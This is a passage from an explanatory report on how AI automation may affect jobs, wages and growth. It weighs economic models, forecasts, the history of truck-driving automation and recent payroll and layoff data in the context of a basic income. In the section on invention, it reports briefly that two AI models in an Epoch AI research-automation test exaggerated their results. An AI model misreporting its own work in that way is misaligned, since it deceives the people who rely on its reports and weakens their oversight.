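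The newest and best models are still expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, or roughly $550,000 over a working year. That may be worthwhile for people who build frontier AI, but few employers would pay it for an accounts clerk. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. The model a company can afford may therefore not be good enough. At the rate Epoch describes, this problem may last only a year or two for any particular task.

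Unreliability is harder to get rid of. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and costs $40 in wages. An AI can attempt it for $1, but someone has to spend 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $10, and redo the task if it is wrong. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the average cost is $25. If it is right only 10% of the time, the average cost is $47, more than the firm would pay without it. Making the AI free would save only another $1 per task in either case, while making it so reliable that nobody had to check its work would cut the cost to $1 and mean the employee was no longer needed for the task.

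Firms can do better than these averages if they can predict which tasks AI will fail. METR found that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's older GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A firm that learned to tell these tasks apart could fully automate the first group, even though the model's overall success rate was only about half.

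### Invention and physical work

AI is weak at coming up with new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar exercise without internet access, and none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. However, OpenAI's researchers told the company that its Codex agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

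These failures give workers limited reassurance, because few jobs require inventing anything. They matter more for how fast AI will improve. If models could design better models, the other limits in this section might not last long.

AI is further behind at physical work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of ordinary computer use, such as filling in forms and updating records. Robots have done much worse at housework. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Care workers, cleaners and plumbers therefore have more time than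 analysts before AI can do their work, although nobody knows how much more.

### Why exposure figures don't predict job losses

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the source of the most famous number in the debate about basic income and automation. It estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70% that they could be automated. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers first judged whether computers could do all of the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then described every occupation by nine characteristics that they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, and the need to persuade or care for people. A statistical model trained on the 70 judgments used these characteristics to estimate the probability for all 702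 occupations in their data.

The 47% figure depends on experts' opinions about 70 occupations and on an arbitrary cut-off. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". Popular accounts usually left out their caveat that they were not trying to predict how many jobs would actually disappear, which would depend on wages, regulation and much else.

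Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a paper for the OECD, objected that people with the same job title do different things. Many bookkeepers, for example, also deal with clients. They used survey answers about what individual workers did and found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Their figure is lower mainly because they looked at individual workers instead of whole occupations. When a computer can do the main part of an occupation, an estimate for the whole occupation can easily overlook the other work people in it do.

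Newer studies use a weaker test. "GPTs are GPTs", the 2023 OpenAI paper that gave the 19% estimate, counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without loss of quality. By that test, a model alone could speed up about 15% of all tasks in the American economy, and software built around such models raised the share to around half. These shares don't predict job losses either, because a faster worker may end up with more clients, like the lawyer drafting contracts.

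The studies also differ on which workers are exposed, and this is where AI's progress has most clearly departed from the older forecast. Frey and Osborne thought that originality and social skill would protect well-paid professionals, so they found the greatest risk in low-paid jobs. They put the risk at 79% for heavy truck drivers and 4% for application software developers. The 2023 study found more exposure in better-paid work, and companies now use AI agents most in software. A basic income based on the 2013 forecast would have been designed with truck drivers and cashiers in mind, and might have been too small to replace much of a programmer's salary.

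### The truck drivers who kept their jobs

Truck driving was the standard example in the UBI debate of 2016 to 2020. It employed many men without degrees, often in towns with few other well-paid jobs, and driverless trucks seemed close. In October 2016 a truck built by Otto, which Uber owned, carried beer for about 120 miles along a Colorado motorway while the driver sat in the sleeping compartment. That December the White House estimated that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. In 2018 Yang told *The New York Times* that a million truck drivers would be out of work within a few years, and that this alone could cause riots.

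The predicted loss of truck-driving jobs to automation has not happened. Uber closed its self-driving truck project in 2018, and several other companies later gave up theirs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million drivers of heavy trucks in May 2016 and nearly 2.1 million in May 2024, an increase of about a fifth. The driverless truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without anyone at the wheel in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the observer did not drive. By October 2025, its driverless trucks had covered about 100,000 miles, roughly what one long-haul driver covers in a year.

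The beer delivery had shown that a truck could drive itself once, on a good road. Reliability took far longer, because a heavy truck has to cope with rare events such as debris, roadworks and a burst tyre, and a single mistake can kill people. Cost was another obstacle, because operators need expensive sensors and people to supervise from a distance. Gittleman and Monaco (2020) pointed out that truckers also inspect vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers, and that many of them make local deliveries on difficult streets. They thought automation put 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs at risk, which would be a serious loss but far below the millions in the headlines.

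Machines can drive, which pessimists doubted, but driverless vehicles arrived later than optimists predicted. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something that would be very hard for computers to learn. By early 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling more than 400,000 rides a week in American cities in cars with no driver. Yang's prediction might still come true in the 2030s, but if the government had introduced a basic income in 2020 to help displaced truckers, there would have been hardly any to help.

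Desk work will probably be automated faster than trucking. An office can start using an AI agent without buying a fleet of vehicles or getting a regulator's permission, and an employee can correct most mistakes before they do any harm. Developers can also release an improved model to every customer at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Staff at an AI company know the tools unusually well, but no trucking company has increased its share of driverless miles that quickly.

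## How economic models turn AI capability into wages and employment

Even if AI can do a job and firms use it to do that job, the result isn't necessarily a lasting fall in demand for human work (the displacement premise). Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, and wages rose for most of that time. Economists use models to work out when automation raises wages and when it lowers them.

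### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, keeping the accounts and dealing with shops. People do some of these tasks and machines do others. Automation means that machines take over a task people used to do.

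Automating a task changes the demand for labour in two opposite ways. The people who did the task lose that work, which is the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so output grows and firms need more people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Suppose an industry produces goods worth 100 and pays 60 of that in wages. If automation cuts labour's share to 50% and raises output to 110, the wage bill falls to 55. If output rises to 130 instead, the wage bill rises to 65.

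Workers therefore have the most to fear from machines that are only slightly better or cheaper than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replaced human staff without working very well. An AI agent that did a $40 task for $38 would be so-so automation, because the worker would lose $40 of pay and the firm would save only $2. If the agent cost $1, the worker would lose the same $40, but the $39 saved could be spent on other things, some of which are made by people. Replacing badly paid workers also tends to be so-so automation, because it saves little.

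Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that if machines become competitive gradually, firms switch to them when they cost the same as workers, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving faster than people do. Much automation is therefore so-so at first. If the price of AI keeps falling as fast as Epoch AI estimates, this stage could be short, but it would last longer in jobs where most of the cost is paying a person to check the results.

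The third effect comes from new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo say always increase the demand for labour. American farming shows how large this effect can be. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour in the whole economy still rose, because activity moved to industry, which used more labour and created new kinds of factory work. Labour's share in industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890.

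Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how these forces compared in the United States after the Second World War. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Productivity growth also slowed. Total wages per head grew by 2.5% a year in the first period and 1.33% in the second, with hardly any growth after 2000.

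They infer displacement and new tasks from changes in each industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital cannot explain, counting falls as displacement and rises as new tasks. Weaker unions or more powerful employers could produce some of the same falls, but they check their estimates against other measures of automation, and the change between the two periods is large. However, the three decades in which displacement exceeded new work brought slow wage growth rather than mass unemployment, which is a weaker version of the third premise than most people arguing for a UBI have in mind.

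The model also does not determine whether weak demand for labour leads to lower pay or fewer jobs. Where a minimum wage, a union agreement or the level of benefits keeps pay from falling below a certain level, firms will hire fewer people. Most of the models in this section assume that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers, so where they predict a collapse in wages, a real country might have unemployment instead.

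### One formula with opposite results

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether AI complements people or substitutes for them. Suppose output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is human work, fixed at 1, and K is machine work. The number ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and output is just the average of the two. At ρ = −1 they are complements, and without people nothing gets made, however many machines there are. If competition makes firms pay people what an extra unit of their work adds to output, the wage is ½Y^(1−ρ). Now let AI progress increase machine work from 1 to 10 and then to 100.

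| | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements (ρ = −1)** | | | |
| Output | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Wage | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Labour share | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Income of machine owners | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| **Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1)** | | | |
| Output | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Wage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Labour share | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Income of machine owners | 0.50 | 5 | 50 |

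When human and machine work are complements, people are the scarce input, and machine work becomes so plentiful that it is almost worthless. Something like this has happened with computers. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, business investment in computer equipment and software has peaked at only about 4% of GDP because the price of computation has fallen almost to zero.

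If AI complements workers, nobody needs a UBI to replace lost wages, and AI could not fund one anyway. At K = 100, taxing away all of the machine owners' income would raise 1% of the wage per worker. If AI substitutes for workers, the same K makes society very unequal, but a 10% tax on the machine owners' income would pay every worker ten times the wage.

But wages don't fall in either case. With perfect substitutes, the worker earns the same as before, while the machine owners earn a hundred times as much. This supports a UBI as a dividend or a way to reduce inequality, but not as a replacement for lost pay. Labour's share of income is a poor guide to how workers are doing. If ρ is close to 0, halfway between the two cases, labour's share stays at 50% and the wage at K = 100 is about 5, higher than in either column.

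### What happens as automation spreads

Wages can fall only if machines become able to do new tasks, which the formula above doesn't allow. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) lets the share of tasks that machines can do rise over time. The tasks complement each other, as spinning and weaving do, but a machine is a perfect substitute for a person in any task it can do.

The two halves of the table show two stages of this model. The model gives the figures for complements when machines can do half of all tasks, and the figures for substitutes when they can do every task. In between, output is ½ ÷ (a²/K + (1−a)²), where a is the share of tasks that machines can do. The next table keeps machine work at 10 and changes only a.

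| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 70% | 3.60 | 2.33 | 65% |
| 80% | 4.81 | 1.85 | 38% |
| 90% | 5.49 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 5.50 | 0.50 | 9% |

At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machines take over more of the work and make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Once machines can do more than about 70% of tasks, workers crowd into fewer tasks, and the wage falls by nearly four-fifths while output is still growing. Above 91%, there aren't enough machines to do every task they could do, so people work alongside them for the same pay. Korinek and Suh's own example has stronger complementarity, and there wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

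Wages are almost the same at 50% automation, just before they rise, as at 80%, just before they collapse. A government that waited for wages to fall before preparing a basic income would start late, and rising pay in jobs that AI has partly automated would not show that those jobs are safe.

With more machine work, the wage starts falling later. If K is 100 instead of 10, the wage rises to about 15 by the time machines can do 90% of tasks, but it is back to 0.50 by 99%. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most desk jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again. Workers in that economy would need a lot of support for some years, but permanent support would be harder to justify.

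### AI as a tool, partial automation and full automation

Growiec and colleagues use a slightly different set-up for the three scenarios from the opening section. They separate AI software from physical capital, which includes computers and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. Output needs both physical capital and cognitive work, and either people or AI can supply the cognitive work.

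| | AI as a tool | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks | People do them with AI's help | AI does some alone, people do the rest | AI can do all of them |
| Labour share in the long run | Holds up | Holds up | Falls towards zero |
| Physical capital's share | Settles at a stable level | Settles at a stable level | Rises towards 100% |
| AI software's share | Rises, then falls to zero | Rises for longer, then falls to zero | May soar, then falls to zero |
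| Inequality | Returns towards its level before AI | The same, but more slowly | Approaches the inequality of capital ownership |

In all three scenarios the income from AI software eventually shrinks to nothing as a share of the economy. Software is easy to copy, so the bottleneck becomes people in the first two scenarios and chips, robots and other hardware in the third. A country that wanted to fund a basic income from AI in the long run would therefore need a claim on the hardware.

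Full automation would greatly increase inequality because, without wages, the distribution of income would come to look like the distribution of capital. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Growiec and colleagues also think manual workers may do better than office workers for a while, if AI becomes capable before there are enough robots for it to control.

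Partial automation looks safe in Growiec and colleagues' table and dangerous in Korinek and Suh's, mostly because of timing. Growiec and colleagues describe the economy after capital has accumulated for as long as necessary, but wages collapse before that point if automation outpaces investment. They deliberately leave out how markets work and how much people save, so they can't say how long the transition would last. A recovery that takes twenty years would do little for someone who is 50 when the transition starts.

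### Whether human work has an upper limit

The long run therefore depends on whether some tasks will always remain for people. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that AI steadily automates harder ones. If there is no hardest task, AI never automates every task. Wages can then rise forever if enough difficult tasks remain, but they eventually collapse if difficult tasks are too rare. If there is a hardest task, AI eventually automates it and wages collapse however much people save and invest.

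Korinek and Suh argue for an upper limit because the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. The main argument against one is that societies may refuse to automate some work even when they could. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. They don't estimate how many would be enough.

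If new jobs only recombine old abilities, an AI that has all of those abilities can do the new jobs too. New jobs appeared after farming was mechanised, but in this case their appearance alone won't keep people employed. Writing instructions for AI models, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading the reply and judging it, all of which people could do long before. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model instead assumes that people have an advantage in new tasks. Autor and Ford disagree on this point.

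Korinek and Suh assume a distribution of task difficulty rather than measuring one. They base the date of full automation on Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AI as capable as people might be 5 to 20 years away. Their simulations therefore show what would happen to wages if Hinton is right, but they aren't evidence for his guess.

When Korinek and Suh allow workers' skills to differ in their model, a shrinking group of superstars earns increasing wages while automation devalues the work of most others. Average wages could then remain high while the typical wage fell. They also calculate that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though the lost output would grow every year.

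### Wages when AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows why wages would stay above zero even if AI could do every job. Restrepo, who also worked on the task model, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. He assumes that AI can do all human work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing but is never free. When a person does an hour of accounting, the computers that would otherwise have done it can do other work, so the hour is worth whatever those computers could produce instead. If replacing that hour would take $5 of computing, competition sets the accountant's hourly pay at $5.

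Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, is essential to economic growth, and AI eventually does all of it, sometimes alongside people. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, is useful but not essential to growth, and some of it may remain entirely human. The ceiling on wages still applies to those jobs. They stay human because so many people want to do them that the pay is too low for automation to be worthwhile.

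Output then grows with computing power but wages do not, so labour's share of output tends to zero. Restrepo notes that computers might eventually perform up to 10^54 operations per second, compared with an estimated 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. Even the combined total for several billion people is negligible by comparison.

In Restrepo's model, total wages also can't fall below their level before AI. Some of the population could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they would earn more there than in the AI economy, their work is being used inefficiently, which Restrepo rules out by assuming competitive markets. The argument needs people and computers to be the only scarce resources. If data centres and automated farms outbid the zone for land and energy, its residents can't produce what they did before. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because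 AI would also help to expand the supply of energy and land, but Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources such as minerals could make the fall in wages worse.

Restrepo's floor is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different baselines. In the worked example, the wage after full automation is 0.50, which is also what workers earn if machines can't do anything. Wages rise to a peak in between, and the collapse is the fall from that peak. Restrepo instead compares wages with those in an economy where computers do no work, a point today's economy passed long ago. His floor offers some reassurance that people won't be destitute, but it doesn't help someone whose mortgage is based on a salary from near the peak.

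Whether wages fall suddenly depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task as it becomes affordable, people move gradually to other tasks, and total wages grow throughout. If computing power is plentiful but nobody has yet worked out how to make AI do certain tasks, firms adopt each breakthrough immediately. People with the affected skills can suddenly lose much of their income, while those whose tasks AI still can't do earn a temporary premium. The present looks like a mixture of the two, with expensive top models and fast-falling prices.

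Restrepo's title refers to what would happen if people stopped working. Today the economy would collapse if half the workforce stopped, but in his AI economy hardly anyone would notice. Hoynes and Rothstein's point that people working less is no great worry if machines are taking the jobs would then apply to almost everyone. Restrepo mentions two ways to share what the owners of computing power earn, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource.

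### Bottlenecks and the speed of change

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects AI to be transformative but slow because of what he calls "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal, although the rest of the machine worked. Similarly, an economy that becomes extremely good at one task doesn't gain much if another task holds everything up. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's comparison with computing. The computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet Americans' average income has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

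The same idea applies to particular jobs. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than people. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating three-quarters of someone's tasks can raise their pay by making the remaining quarter more valuable. But driving is almost all of an Uber driver's job, so self-driving cars lower drivers' wages.

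Jones and Tonetti calculate how much the economy would gain if AI did some tasks infinitely well and the rest stayed the same. The answer depends on the share of GDP that those tasks account for now, s, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

In the worked example, ρ = −1 is the same as σ = 0.5. Software is about 2% of GDP, so at that value free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of GDP and prefer σ = 0.3. With those figures, doing all cognitive work infinitely well would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

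That is surprisingly little, but the result is very sensitive to σ. At 0.5 GDP rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which in their model is also the elasticity between tasks. In this formula, 0.8 would make GDP five times as large. Economists estimated these elasticities from past changes in capital and labour, and nobody has seen what happens when one type of work becomes almost unlimited. The claim that AI must have modest effects on growth is therefore less certain than it sounds.

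Weak links both slow growth and protect wages. If human work is the bottleneck, AI won't make a country enormously rich, but its people will be well paid. If AI removes the bottlenecks, wages lose that protection, but the country has far more to share out. This should reassure supporters of a UBI, since the money would tend to be available when people need it. The exception is so-so automation, which can create the need without the money, much as Ford warned. It could last for years in industries where AI is barely good enough to replace workers.

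Jones and Tonetti also simulate how fast AI could remove the bottlenecks. In their model, automation helps people discover new ideas, which speed up automation. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060. This happens because nothing in the model limits growth any longer, so it isn't a literal forecast. If even 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

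To estimate how much work machines had already taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list 150 essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improve faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but halving the rate of automation lowers that figure to at least 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

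### Why growth forecasts range from almost nothing to 20% a year

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel changed some of his data choices and got 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation makes the economy grow ten times as fast as it does under business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts business-as-usual growth at about 2% a year, which implies roughly 20% a year under full automation.

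Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu's figure is an addition to productivity growth, while Korinek and Suh's is the growth of the whole economy, including growth from building more machines. The larger part comes from their different assumptions about AI. In Acemoglu's method, the gain from automation is roughly the share of work that AI takes over multiplied by the fraction of the cost it saves on that work. If AI took over 5% of the economy's work in ten years and saved a fifth of the cost, the total gain would be 1%, or 0.1% a year. The gain would be much larger only if AI did much more of the work or did it much more cheaply.

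Korinek and Suh assume that AI will be able to do all work within 5 to 20 years. Once it can, human labor no longer limits growth, because machines can produce more machines, and output rises for as long as investment continues. The argument about weak links then doesn't apply. The two forecasts therefore differ less over economics than over how many tasks AI will do, and how soon. Acemoglu published his estimate when AI agents could rarely finish a task that took a person an hour, so its assumptions about capability are out of date. His doubts about how quickly and profitably firms will use AI have held up better.

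We will not quickly learn from economic growth which forecast is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether AI eventually automates everything or some tasks always need people. Their faster simulation is easier to test, because growth is above 4% a year from the beginning and close to 10% by 2040.

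## What labour market data show so far

Employment records provide an earlier test of the deployment and displacement premises than growth figures, because firms update their payrolls every month. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many firms have started using AI with little effect on total employment, but young people have found fewer openings in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists still disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

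### How far firms have deployed AI

Early in 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains so far. Many firms therefore use AI, but in a limited way, which may be why the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still calls adoption modest.

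The firms Genre and Parpais surveyed expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. The productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model relies on automated products becoming cheaper. If firms keep the savings as profit instead, new demand for workers has to come from the owners' spending.

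In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because firms that expect to grow also have more reason to invest in AI.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

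The data show no widespread job loss. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

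The 19% is not an unemployment rate. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Still, employment in every older age group grew.

Firms hired fewer exposed young workers but did not dismiss them more often than before. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, by contrast, grew by about 10%. The fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, and complements knowledge learned on the job.

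The main weakness is the sample, because the ADP clients in the study are larger than the typical American firm and their jobs are more exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their 2022 to 2024 results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The national shortfall could therefore be much smaller than 19%. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

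*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) finds a similar pattern in France. It combines administrative records of hiring and contract endings from January 2019 to March 2026 with the bank's survey of AI use. A language model rated how much of each occupation AI could do, and put translators, journalists and financial analysts among the most exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that after November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations.

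The fall in hiring does not mean that France has lost 75,000 jobs a year, because young people in exposed occupations also left their permanent jobs less often. Contract endings fell by 23% in those occupations, compared with 6% in the least exposed ones. Firms have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer staff leave, so the fall in departures may explain some of the fall in hiring. Bergeaud and colleagues find no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also found that AI had affected hiring more than existing workers.

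### Why Danish workers show no effect

Denmark allows a more direct test because researchers know which workers use AI, instead of inferring it from their occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of workers and employers to official records of earnings and hours. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in earnings and hours between workers who took up AI chatbots and those who didn't.

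Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years. This held for intensive users, workers who reported large gains and early-career jobs. However, employers added tasks such as checking AI output and integrating AI into other systems, and some users moved to better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings noticeably.

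The study compares workers who use AI with those who don't, so it would miss harm to both groups, such as AI letting agencies manage with fewer translators. It also covers chatbots, which answer questions, and not agents that can finish several hours of work. It is good evidence that giving workers a chatbot did not quickly make them redundant, but weaker evidence about how many people firms will want to hire.

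### Missing office jobs

The largest estimate in the debate is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth trend would give. It comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which AI companies help to fund, as described by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. Extending the trend to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall more to a lack of hiring than to layoffs, which is consistent with the payroll data.

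The figure depends on the assumption that office work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, and it may not have. The timing also weakens an explanation based on AI alone, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not finish much office work by itself. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Its evidence on job advertisements is more specific to AI but more modest. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings in industries where AI is widespread was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while their share in the wider economy hardly changed.

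### What layoff announcements measure

Newspapers often get their figures for jobs lost to AI from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October and the most for any November since 2022 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

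From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier. AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If the total had stayed level, AI's share would have been about 12%. The cuts attributed to AI are also small next to ordinary turnover, since American employers laid off or discharged roughly 1.7 million people a month in 2025.

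These are announced job cuts, and some take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also choose what reason to give for the cuts. An executive may prefer to tell investors that the company is adopting AI rather than that sales are weak, and critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat.

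The count also misses unannounced cuts at small firms, contractors who stop getting work, and employees who leave and are not replaced. Above all, it misses people whom firms would otherwise have hired. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that AI affects employment mainly through hiring, a count of layoffs would miss most of its effect even if every employer were honest. Many of the companies that blamed AI in November were consumer goods makers and insurers, so employers well outside the technology industry now give AI as a reason for cuts.

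### Rival explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, are among those who point to interest rates, and they called the Stanford paper's AI explanation flawed. In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and for two other possible causes. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

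| What they allowed for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates make no difference to the gap, which kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

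Allowing for education matters much more. It halves the gap, and the last figure in the table is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two ways to read this. If something else has hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. If AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. The data can't distinguish between the two readings.

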